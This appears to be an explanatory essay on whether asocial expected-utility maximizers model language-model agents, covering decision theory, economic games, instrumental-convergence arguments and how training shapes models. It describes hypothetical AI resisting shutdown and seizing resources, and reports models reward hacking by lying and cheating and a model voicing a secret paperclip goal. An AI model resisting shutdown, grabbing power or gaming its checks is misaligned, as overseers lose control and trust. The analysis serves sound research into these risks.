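# Are asocial expected-utility maximizers adequate models of language-model agents?

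## What does it mean to model an AI agent as an asocial expected-utility maximizer?

An asocial expected-utility maximizer is an idealized decision-maker that scores every possible outcome of its actions, weights each score by the outcome's probability and takes the action with the highest total. It gives no intrinsic weight to the welfare, approval or norms of other agents, which matter to it only where they affect its results. Economists have long used a similar model, *homo economicus*, and game theory and many arguments about AI risk use a similar model of advanced AI. Naudé (2023) suggested in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* that AI systems may resemble *homo economicus* more closely than people do.

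It is harder to say whether this model suits the AI agents now in use. Those agents run on language models, which developers train first on human writing and later on feedback and tasks, and many of them share, reciprocate and follow norms, though unevenly. Part of the difficulty is that the asocial-maximizer model combines two assumptions: coherence, which means that the agent's choices are consistent with a single stable utility function, and asociality, which concerns what that function contains. An experiment can refute either assumption without refuting the other.

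### Expected utility and its axioms

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of winning $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. If utility equals dollars, the lottery's expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 300 + 0.2 × 200 = 180, and the agent will turn down a sure $170 to play. Suppose instead that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and utility is the square root of the prize. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 17.32 + 0.2 × 14.14, or about 13.02, while the utility of a sure $170 is about 13.04, so this agent takes the sure money. Both agents maximize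 expected utility, and they differ only in their attitude to risk.

An expected-utility maximizer's choice can depend on the sizes of its utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If the utilities are 10 for walking dry and unencumbered, 5 for dry with an umbrella and 0 for wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but the expected utilities are 4 for taking the umbrella and 4.4 for leaving it, so maximizing expected utility now means leaving it behind.

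In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from an agent's preferences among lotteries. Those preferences have to meet certain conditions, which modern textbooks state as four axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that, if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both options does not change which one the agent prefers. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

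By the theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales. The theorem therefore provides no common scale for comparing different agents' utilities.

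The theorem describes an agent's choices and does not specify how the agent makes them. *Expected utility agent*, a reference page from the LessWrong forum, distinguishes an agent that "can be viewed as" a maximizer from an agent that is one. Any agent that obeys the axioms can be viewed as a maximizer, even if nothing inside it stores a utility function or computes an expectation. The lack of a visible utility function in a language model's network therefore does not refute the maximizer model, and a good fit to the language model's choices would not establish that the network contains such a function.

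### Selfishness is a separate assumption

The four axioms do not specify whose welfare the outcomes concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that the theory does not require selfish preferences; a person may prefer giving to charity over lavish dinners, or prefer dying over letting a child die. An altruistic donor, for example, may maximize expected utility where utility is the number of children vaccinated. Given a choice between 40 certain vaccinations and a 50% chance of 100 (otherwise none), this donor takes the gamble because its expected number of vaccinations is 50. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world also fits the theorem. It is not selfish in the everyday sense, because it seeks nothing for itself, but it is asocial, because the welfare of others does not enter its calculation.

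Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, showed that real people can satisfy one of the two assumptions without the other. They had 176 economics students divide tokens with an anonymous partner in a series of decisions, eight for most students and eleven for the last group. A token might be worth three points to the giver and one to the partner in one decision, and the reverse in another. Students therefore had to give up more in some decisions than in others to give their partner a point, so the economists could check each student's choices for contradictions. Roughly, a student who picks division A when B was available should not elsewhere pick B when A was available with tokens left over (GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, extends this to chains of choices).

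Only three of the 176 students broke the rule badly, so over 98% chose as if they had a stable utility function. By comparison, 78% of simulated students who chose at random on the eight decisions broke the rule. Yet only about a quarter of the real students were selfish money-maximizers. The students chose among sure divisions of money, so the experiment tested whether their allocations were consistent but did not test independence, the axiom that governs gambles.

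Their data include three of the four possible combinations of coherence and sociality. Forty students were coherent and asocial. They kept everything in every decision, so the formula "utility equals my own payoff" describes their choices completely. Another 36 were coherent and social. Of these, 25 always equalized the two payoffs, which exactly fits a utility equal to the smaller payoff, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more from it, which exactly fits a utility equal to the sum of the payoffs. Subject 40 was social and incoherent, passing tokens to the partner in a pattern so contradictory that no well-behaved utility function could have produced it.

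For an agent that is asocial and incoherent, philosophers have Warren Quinn's self-torturer, a man wired to a machine whose dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each step up adds an imperceptible amount of pain and pays him $10,000. At every setting he prefers to go one step higher, yet he would rather be at 0 than in agony at 1,000. His preferences run in a circle, and they concern nothing but his own money and his own pain. (Quinn thought such preferences might be rationally permissible, so incoherence here means only a violation of the axioms.)

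An agent is social in this sense if it has other-regarding preferences, which include envy and spite as well as generosity. In the session that tested for envy or spite, Andreoni and Miller found that 23% of students would give up some of their own money to reduce their partner's.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most tests of asociality use simple games, and the best known is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy’s *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) credits it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With a common set of payoffs, the row player's points first, the game looks like this:

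| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A self-regarding player compares its own payoffs for each move the other player could make. If the other cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3; if the other defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so two such players both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player could gain by changing only its own move.

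The argument depends on whether the payoffs are utilities or amounts of something like points or dollars. If they are utilities, they already include whatever the players feel about each other, and defection follows from coherence alone. If they are points or dollars, defection follows only on the further assumption that each player cares only about its own. The economist Colin Camerer noted that most theories avoid the issue by treating payoffs as utilities, but that once experimenters measure payoffs in money, predictions depend on exactly how players combine their own payoffs with those of others. A player who values the sum of the two payoffs does better by cooperating whatever the other does, because the sum is 6 rather than 5 if the other cooperates and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects. With these payoffs, the same is true of any player who values the other's point at more than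 two-thirds of its own.

Repeating the dilemma does not lead two self-regarding players to cooperate if both know when the game will end. Suppose it lasts ten rounds. In round ten, there are no later rounds to influence, so both players defect as they would in a one-shot dilemma. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate and they defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. The players end up with 10 points each, when steady cooperation would have given them 30 each.

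The argument also requires each player to be sure that the other is rational, that the other is sure of the same about them, and so on, and to go on believing this even after the other has cooperated several times in a row. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that the argument fails if a player has a small suspicion that the other is following tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move). Two self-regarding players can then rationally cooperate until near the end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of known length much as they play games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds.

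Backward induction cannot start without a known last round. Suppose another round follows with probability 0.9, and the other player cooperates until the first defection and never again. Cooperating throughout is then worth 30 points in expectation, while defecting now is worth 14, with 5 points from this round and an expected 9 from later rounds at 1 point each. The asocial player therefore cooperates purely out of self-interest. This makes cooperation in a repeated game weak evidence of a cooperative disposition, and a one-shot game is a much cleaner test.

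Even in the one-shot game, an entirely selfish agent may cooperate with a copy of itself, such as another instance of the same language model. Whether it does depends on which probabilities it uses to calculate expected utility, and decision theorists disagree about which ones it should use. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its action causes, so it defects regardless of what it expects the copy to do. Under evidential decision theory, it also considers what its action reveals about the copy's choice. If it thinks the copy will make the same choice with probability q, its expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting, so it cooperates when q exceeds 5/7, about 71%.

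### Three other games

In the public goods game, each member of a group receives some points and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the group. If four players have 10 points each and the pot is doubled, each point contributed returns only half a point to its contributor. A self-regarding player would therefore contribute nothing. If all four players do this, they end with 10 points each, but they would have had 20 each if everyone had contributed everything.

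In the dictator game, a player decides once how to divide a sum with a passive recipient. A self-regarding player keeps it all. Pollock remarks in *experimental games* that this is hardly a game, since only one person acts. But this also makes it a useful measure of regard for others, because fear of retaliation cannot explain a gift.

The ultimatum game lets the recipient accept or reject the proposed split, and rejection leaves both players with nothing. A self-regarding responder accepts any positive amount, so a self-regarding proposer who expects this offers the smallest positive amount possible. High offers are ambiguous, because a self-regarding proposer will also offer a lot if they expect the responder to reject low offers. Rejections of positive offers are evidence against self-interest, because the responder gives up the offered amount and, in a single round, gains nothing in return.

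People depart from all these predictions. In the ultimatum game, according to SIUE's *Behavioral game theory*, most offers fall around 40% to 50%, and responders typically reject offers below 30%. Students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave away about 23% of the money when a token was worth the same to both sides. Fehr and Charness (2025) reviewed the whole literature in *Social Preferences* and concluded that purely self-interested people are a minority. The asocial maximizer was therefore already a doubtful model of people before anyone applied it to AI agents.

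### What a language-model agent is, and what it is paid

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as the model plus a "harness", the code that writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls tools such as a web browser and keeps track of what has happened so far. The harness runs the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing the result, without a person steering each step. The task usually comes from someone else, the agent's principal. Most game experiments use a much simpler setup, in which the researcher describes the rules in a prompt and the model answers with a move or a number.

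Applying the theory to a language model takes some care, starting with the payoffs. Experimental economists pay participants real money so that the points in a game matter to them; Andreoni and Miller paid ten cents a point. This practice is based on induced-value theory, which holds that cash rewards isolate economic behaviour from whatever else participants care about, though *Experimental methods revisiting* points out that people bring their own motives into the laboratory anyway. A language model told that it will receive 5 points usually receives nothing beyond the number in its prompt. If it defects, it may be treating the points as its goal, inferring that the researcher wants a high score, or writing what a player in such a story would typically do. How its behaviour generalizes to a situation with real stakes would depend on which of these led it to defect.

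Prompts can also supply the preference. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments in game theory* (2025) describes the earliest study of this kind, in which researchers told GPT models to care about fairness, the total payoff or only their own payoff. Without such an instruction, the most advanced model they tested consistently chose the division with the largest total payoff. When a model told to be selfish plays selfishly, this shows little more than that it can follow the instruction.

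Calling an agent asocial requires specifying whose payoff counts as its own. A software agent that haggles hard over a price for its principal may look selfish to the other party while seeking nothing for itself. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on the range of settings considered. Andreoni and Miller tested each student within one fixed setting, and they expected anonymity or the framing of the decision to change people's preferences. A language model might likewise be consistent within one prompt and follow a different utility function under the next. Whether that counts as one incoherent agent or several coherent ones depends on whether "the agent" means the model or the model in a particular harness with a particular task.

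### What "adequate" could mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes three ways economists use the theory: as a standard for how people should decide, as a description of how they do decide, and as a tool that may predict their choices correctly even if it gets their psychology wrong. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004) says that self-interest can be a useful working assumption, but also reports how many people violate it. For language-model agents, "adequate" could mean at least three things.

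Modeling an AI agent as an asocial expected-utility maximizer could mean using that model to predict the agent's behavior. The model is then adequate if it predicts what current agents do, in games and at work, better than rival models do. Experiments on current systems can settle whether it does.

Modeling an AI agent this way could mean adopting a cautious worst-case assumption. A designer of contracts or oversight may assume that agents are selfish without believing that they are, just as an engineer may design a bridge for a load it will never carry. This approach works only if arrangements that are robust to an asocial maximizer are also robust to the agents they will in fact govern. They may not be, because a spiteful agent will give up some of its own gains to do harm that a selfish agent would have no reason to do.

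Modelling agents this way could also be a forecast about future systems. Current agents may be inconsistent and fairly generous, but more capable ones may still become coherent and asocial under further training or competition. Today's behaviour is only indirect evidence for or against that forecast. How behaviour changes as models improve and developers train them harder on results is better evidence.

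## Why have game theorists and AI-risk researchers used this model?

Economists and AI-risk researchers adopted the model because it lets them predict what agents will do without first finding out what each one cares about. Economists assumed that people pursue their own gain. AI-risk researchers argued that agents with very different goals would need many of the same things. These predictions depend heavily on assumptions about what the utility function contains, and critics in both fields have attacked those assumptions.

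### Self-interest in economics

*Homo economicus* (Rodriguez-Sickert, 2009) traces the modern idea of economic man to John Stuart Mill's writings of the 1840s. Mill meant it as an abstraction that let political economy study people only as beings who want wealth and can judge how to get it. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics was that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". But he thought the typical person of his century was an "impure egoist" with some concern for others, and that this concern counted for little in war and trade, the two activities he wanted to analyse.

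Edgeworth based his economic theory on the premise that people are self-interested, even though he thought it false. In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Sen (1977) explains this partly by the question Edgeworth was trying to settle. Since Adam Smith, economists had wanted to know whether a market of self-interested people could produce an orderly and in some sense good result. Edgeworth showed that it could under certain conditions. Once a competitive market has settled, no group of traders can do better by trading only among themselves, though someone who started out poor may still be poor. Because the question is about self-interested people, the proof holds whether or not real people are selfish, but a forecast of what real people will do depends on whether they are.

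Game theory formally treats payoffs as utilities, which makes its predictions hard to test. If two people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with money payoffs, a theorist can always reply that they must have cared about each other, so their utilities made it a different game. No experiment could refute a theory defended this way. If researchers instead assume that each player cares only about their own money, the payoff table alone gives a definite prediction. This is much of the case for self-interest as a first approximation, and it is a good case as long as researchers then test the prediction.

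Sen called the escape route "definitional egoism". An economist who sees a person choose one thing over another declares that the person prefers it, then defines the person's utility as a number that is higher for preferred things. Consistent egoists and consistent altruists then both maximize "their own utility", so maximizing it doesn't imply selfishness. The approach still rules out inconsistency, such as choosing tea over coffee and then coffee over tea. But Sen pointed out that even this is hard to test outside a laboratory, because the person may like variety or may have changed their mind.

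Sen's other complaint was that the approach hides differences between motives. If knowing that someone is torturing prisoners makes you ill, your concern is what Sen called sympathy. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed and says that he would have taken the small one. The second replies that, in that case, the first has what he wanted. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he lost nothing by getting it. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to good manners.

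Economists can represent sympathy in a utility function by adding a term for other people's welfare, and Sen later accepted that an extended version of the standard theory could include it. Commitment is harder to represent because a committed person may knowingly choose what leaves them worse off. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concluded that the two differ in the reason for the choice, not in how much welfare the chooser expects from it. This distinction matters for any test of asociality, because a player who gives away half the money might care about the recipient or might be following a norm about sharing, and the amount given is the same in both cases.

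### What people do in the games

Until about 2000, nearly all the evidence against the self-interest model came from university students. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reported games played in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. The games were mostly played for money, and the stake in the ultimatum game was worth a day or two's wages. The self-interest model failed in every society, and in more varied ways than among students.

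In the ultimatum game, average offers ranged from 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, compared with about 44% in industrial societies. Fear of rejection does not explain the generosity. The Aché of Paraguay offered 51% on average and rejected none of the 51 offers, including some below 20%. Where Henrich and colleagues could estimate the most profitable offer, only Hadza proposers in Tanzania came close to it, but Hadza responders contradicted the model by rejecting 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half nearly as often as low ones. In their societies, a large gift puts the recipient under an obligation to the giver.

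Many groups made only 20 to 40 offers, so the figures for single groups are less reliable than the pattern across groups. Offers were higher where people depended more on cooperation for their living and where they traded more in markets. Together, these two measures accounted for 68% of the variation between groups. Age, sex and relative wealth did not predict what individuals offered. The researchers thought players asked themselves what familiar situation the game was like and then did what was fitting there. For example, Orma herders in Kenya called the public goods game a *harambee* game, after their custom of village collections for schools and roads, and put in 58% of their money.

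None of this shows that people are incoherent. Henrich and colleagues kept the rational-actor framework but proposed that people's preferences take others into account and are shaped by daily life. In a longer report of the same project, *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) called the assumption they rejected the selfishness axiom, which holds that people maximize their own material gains and expect others to do the same. They also answered the common doubt that people in such experiments are generous only because little is at stake. In ultimatum games, raising the stakes to as much as three months' income had made little difference.

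The game theorist Ken Binmore objected, in a commentary printed with that paper, that economics has no such axiom. He said the theory assumes only consistency, and how far people maximize income is a question for experiments. He argued that experiments with practised players often support income maximization. Students new to a public goods game contribute around half of what they could, but after about ten rounds, with new partners each time, some 90% contribute nothing. Binmore thinks newcomers start by following whatever social norm the game brings to mind and then adapt to the payoffs.

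The ultimatum game is an exception, and Binmore offered a reason. If a responder will reject anything under 40%, the proposer's best offer is 40%, and the responder then has nothing to gain from a different rule. The same is true of any other division, so every split can be a Nash equilibrium between two income maximizers. Rejecting an offer of 30% would cost the responder money, but a responder who never gets such an offer never loses that money, and so may never unlearn the rule.

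Binmore's defence works well for practised players who cannot punish free riders. It is weaker as a general account of motives, because contributions would also fall if many players gave only as long as others did. It also does not cover first encounters, where Binmore himself expected norms to govern behaviour.

### How the model reached AI

AI researchers borrowed expected utility from economics. Naudé quotes the AI researchers David Parkes and Michael Wellman, who described their field's aim as building "a synthetic homo economicus". The utility function has other names in AI, such as objective function or reward function. With its sign reversed, it is the loss function that training is designed to minimize.

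Naudé points out that the standard formula includes only a decision's effects on the agent making it, so anyone who wants harm to other people to count has to add a term for it. An artificial agent built to this formula would therefore be asocial by default, even if nobody designed it to dislike people.

The list of other names also obscures the difference between what training optimizes and what the trained system pursues. The training procedure minimizes a loss function, but it doesn't follow that the trained system pursues a low loss, or pursues anything, when someone later uses it. For example, a program selected for winning at chess may contain a search for winning positions, a large set of habits that tend to win, or both.

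### The argument about AI risk

In an early and influential version of the argument, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) held that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk that year, he gave the example of a chess robot. The robot has no goal of harming anyone, but it can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More hardware would help it win, so it also has a reason to take more.

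The argument begins with the claim that capable agents become coherent. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, reasoned that an agent whose choices do not fit expected utility can be exploited, meaning that it can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose the traveller starts in Chicago with $300 and will pay $10 for any move to a city it prefers. It pays $10 to go to New York, $10 to go on to Memphis and $10 to return to Chicago, which leaves it with $270. After ten laps it has no money left, even though it preferred each destination to the city it was leaving. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits the traveller's preferences, because Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York a higher one than Chicago, and Chicago a higher one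 than Memphis.

Competitors in a market and predators in nature exploit only the weaknesses they happen to find. Omohundro expected a self-modifying system to look for all its weaknesses, including those nobody had yet exploited, and to remove them when doing so took few enough resources. The system would end up behaving as expected-utility theory prescribes. This is the step in the argument that requires coherence, but it does not require asociality, since a money pump would also ruin a charity with circular preferences.

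The next claim, which Bostrom (2012) named instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that almost any goal makes certain things useful: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent that survives can keep working on its goal, and one that lets someone change its goal will probably not achieve the original. More resources may be useful even for a modest goal. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to keep checking the count, as long as each check makes success slightly more likely and it has no better use for those resources.

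This step requires an agent that has goals about the future and plans how to achieve them. The agent does not have to be perfectly coherent, since people with thoroughly inconsistent preferences still look for money and avoid death. It does not have to be asocial either, because an altruistic donor who wants as many children vaccinated as possible also has a use for more money and a longer life.

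Bostrom and Omohundro both allowed exceptions. A partner may refuse to deal with an agent that would break its word whenever doing so served its goals. According to Bostrom, such an agent may have reason to make keeping its commitments one of its final goals, and to let others verify that it has done so. Omohundro mentions an agent that comes to value revenge so that its threats are credible. An asocial agent could thus have asocial reasons to start valuing promise-keeping or revenge for its own sake, and it would then no longer fit the model.

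The last claim, that a goal not aimed at human welfare gives people no protection, introduces asociality. Bostrom bases this claim on his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi may work peacefully with people while that produces the most digits. But if it expected to produce more digits by destroying people, nothing in its goal would stop it from doing so.

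This step does not require complete asociality. Suppose that seizing some resource would advance an agent's goal by 10 units and reduce human welfare by 100 units, and that the agent values each unit of human welfare at some fraction of a unit of its own goal. If the fraction is zero, the agent gains 10 units by seizing the resource. If the fraction is 0.05, it still gains 5. It leaves the resource alone only if the fraction is above 0.1. Evidence that an agent cares somewhat about others therefore does not by itself refute the argument.

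As Bostrom says, the orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. He adds separately that an agent with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would probably be easier to build than one with human values. He made this guess about engineering before anyone had built a general-purpose agent out of human writing. He also limits his boldest conclusions, about unlimited expansion, to an agent with no serious rivals. He writes that the instrumental reasons are more complicated among agents of similar power, in ways nobody fully understands.

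### Does avoiding exploitation require expected utility?

The money pump works on a traveller who considers one trip at a time. Suppose instead that the traveller knows the seller will offer the three trips in order and will leave for good after any refusal. It can see that, once in Memphis, it would accept the last trip and end up in Chicago, $30 poorer. When the seller offers Memphis, it therefore compares stopping in New York, $10 poorer, with finishing in Chicago, $30 poorer, and it refuses. It has paid $10 for one move that it wanted, and its preferences are still circular. (Philosophers, among them Wlodek Rabinowicz and Johan Gustafsson, have devised more elaborate pumps that catch agents who look ahead in this way.)

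Bostrom himself doubted that the threat of exploitation was enough. He was writing about inconsistent beliefs, which bookmakers can exploit in much the same way. He noted that an agent that expects to meet no such bookmakers, or has a policy of not betting, loses little by leaving some inconsistencies in place and saves the effort of removing them. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales examined the whole argument, which holds that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation requires acting as if one maximized expected utility, and that advanced AI will therefore act that way. Bales concluded that the argument fails, but in a way that helps show how to model such systems.

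In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputes the claim that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation. The well-known theorems, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, describe agents that satisfy the axioms, but they do not show that an agent that violates the axioms must end up with something worse than it could have had. Thornley's main counterexample is an agent that violates completeness.

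Suppose a foundation cannot rank a malaria project against a school, and adding $1,000 to the malaria project does not settle the comparison. The foundation is not indifferent between the original options, because the extra $1,000 would then make it prefer the malaria project. If it holds the malaria project with the extra $1,000, it may agree to swap it for the school, since it prefers neither. For the same reason, it may then swap the school for the malaria project without the $1,000, leaving it $1,000 worse off. It can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. This rule blocks the second swap without requiring the foundation to decide whether malaria matters more than schooling.

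John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences would often do better by its own standards if it committed in advance to a way of settling the comparisons it leaves open. Capable agents would then drift towards complete preferences even if nobody could exploit them. This is a reasonable argument about incentives, but it is not a theorem, and it applies only to agents that can and would revise their own preferences. Thornley has since proposed deliberately training agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they have no preference about when someone switches them off. If that can work, designers have some control over how coherent an agent becomes.

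### If any behaviour maximizes something

Thornley asked whether capable agents must maximize expected utility, but Rohin Shah's *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018) points out that every agent already does, under some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches is a perfect expected-utility maximizer if its utility function assigns 1 to the history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Yet this gives no reason to fear that the robot will seize resources. The traveller can also be described as an expected-utility maximizer. If it values the journey round the three cities and not the city where it ends up, it bought ten laps at a price it was happy to pay.

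Sen had made nearly the same objection to economists forty years earlier, and the remedy is the same too. Economists got testable predictions by assuming that payoffs were money. In the argument about AI, coherence constrains an agent's behaviour only if we assume that its utility depends on something like the final state of the world or the resources it holds, and not on arbitrary details of what it did along the way. Another common suggestion is to count an agent as a maximizer only if a fairly simple utility function predicts its behaviour better than other descriptions do. Both remedies work, but each adds a premise about what the agent cares about that does not follow from any theorem. Researchers who test language models for coherence must likewise first decide which outcomes the models are choosing between.

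Shah did not conclude that goal-directed AI is unlikely. People may build it deliberately, because a system that pursues a goal across many situations is useful. This is a sensible economic reason to expect goal-directed systems, but only about as goal-directed as their buyers want, which may not be close to the ideal maximizer.

### Do most goals favour seeking power?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many of the goals an agent could have about the world would lead it to protect itself and gather resources. Decision theorists have tried to test this claim by imagining agents with randomly chosen goals.

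For example, imagine an agent that can open one of two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second to a choice between B and C. If the agent ranks the three outcomes at random, each has a one-third chance of being its favourite, so it opens the second door with probability 2/3. With nine outcomes behind the second door, the probability would be 9/10. An agent guided only by random preferences will therefore usually keep its options open. If opening the first door means letting someone switch the agent off, most random goals would give it a reason to choose the second. That reason is weaker if the agent has little control over what happens behind the second door, for instance if it could only make B slightly more likely than C.

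J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) examined the general case and found a bias of this kind towards having more choices later. It also found biases towards options that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. Bostrom had predicted the last of these, but Gallow found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list. Gallow concluded that these results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. A defender of Bostrom can answer that survival and resources matter because they usually bring more choices later. They often do, but this has to be established for each situation.

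In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubted how much it helps with prediction. Often no one can tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether controlling a shipping company or a newspaper gives more power depends on whether the agent wants to move goods or change minds. The difficulty shrinks as power becomes nearly total, because an agent that controls almost everything can do both. Tarsney therefore found the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. That description fits the superintelligence without rivals that Bostrom had in mind much better than it fits a system that books travel or repairs code under supervision.

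### A conditional claim

These objections leave a conditional part of the argument intact. If an agent pursues stable goals about the world over long periods, gives people little or no weight in those goals, and could gain a great deal of power, then it has reason to preserve itself and to take resources at people's expense. An agent can meet these conditions without satisfying every axiom, so Thornley and Bales have weakened one argument for this conclusion but have not refuted the conclusion.

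Language-model agents meet the first condition only if training gives them goals that persist from one prompt to the next, or if a harness keeps them working towards a goal. No theorem about rational choice can establish either. The second condition depends on where their goals come from. Bostrom listed convergent reasons as one of several ways to predict what an artificial agent would want. Another was inheritance, since an AI made by copying a human brain might keep some of that person's motives, although the copying could corrupt them. A language model learns to write from what people wrote, though it isn't a copy of anyone's brain, and the asocial model excludes any regard for others it acquired from that writing.

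## What does training on human text and feedback put into a model?

Developers first train a language model to predict human text. They then usually train it to imitate chosen answers, win the approval of raters, follow written principles and succeed at tasks that a computer can check. All of these stages reward outputs rather than concern for other people as such, and the same output can come from concern, habit or calculation. Researchers therefore have to infer what training put into a model from its behavior in situations that the training did not cover.

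### Predicting human text

In pretraining, a model receives part of a text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the actual continuation more probable. It scores predictions only on accuracy, whether the text is a fraudster's email or a charity's newsletter.

Accurate prediction requires some representation of people, though. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story completed by one of Anthropic's pretrained models. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. David writes a lukewarm reference and spoils her chances. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows, and it has to be able to write characters who act as selfishly as David does.

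Pretraining therefore supplies a range of personas rather than a single disposition. Human writing is full of people who share, apologise and keep promises even when they lose by it, and a model that continues such writing will often produce the same conduct. This is the main reason to expect social behaviour from language models. But the writing also includes misers, bullies, swindlers and many fictional machines, some of them asocial maximizers, and models learn to write these characters too. Marks and colleagues opened Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it very unlikely that anything in Claude's later training rewarded this goal, but it appears often in stories about AI takeover.

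The mix of characters in the pretraining text seems to affect how the assistant behaves. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to that text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

### Selecting from what pretraining supplied

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on far fewer texts, mostly dialogues in which an assistant answers well. It rewards closely matching those answers, so considerate examples make considerate answers more probable, although a model could match them by learning little more than their tone. Much of the assistant's behavior may already be available before this stage. In 2021, Askell and colleagues made a pretrained model act as a rudimentary assistant just by placing fourteen sample conversations before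 the user's question.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the preferred kinds more probable. Often another model does the rating. People tend to approve of patience, tact and fairness, but they may also approve of flattery and of confident claims they cannot check. Steven Byrnes (2025) adds in *Foom & Doom 2* that raters cannot favour lasting kindness over kindness that would end at the first chance of a profitable betrayal, because the two look the same to them.

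Some developers also write down principles and reward answers that a judge, usually another model, finds consistent with them. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Written principles can describe traits that few human characters have, such as being comfortable with being switched off. Descriptions alone can change how a model behaves. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though that training had included no examples of it doing so. It is easy to check whether an answer is in German, but a judge has to decide what counts as fair, and a model trained on a principle like fairness may learn the judge's preferences instead.

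Training on checkable tasks rewards code that passes its tests and correct mathematical answers. It may also favour persistence and care. It does not reward consideration for others unless the task requires it. Where the checker has a loophole, training rewards cheating as much as honest work. Byrnes notes that some early training environments had bugs of this kind and that models succeeded in them by lying and cheating.

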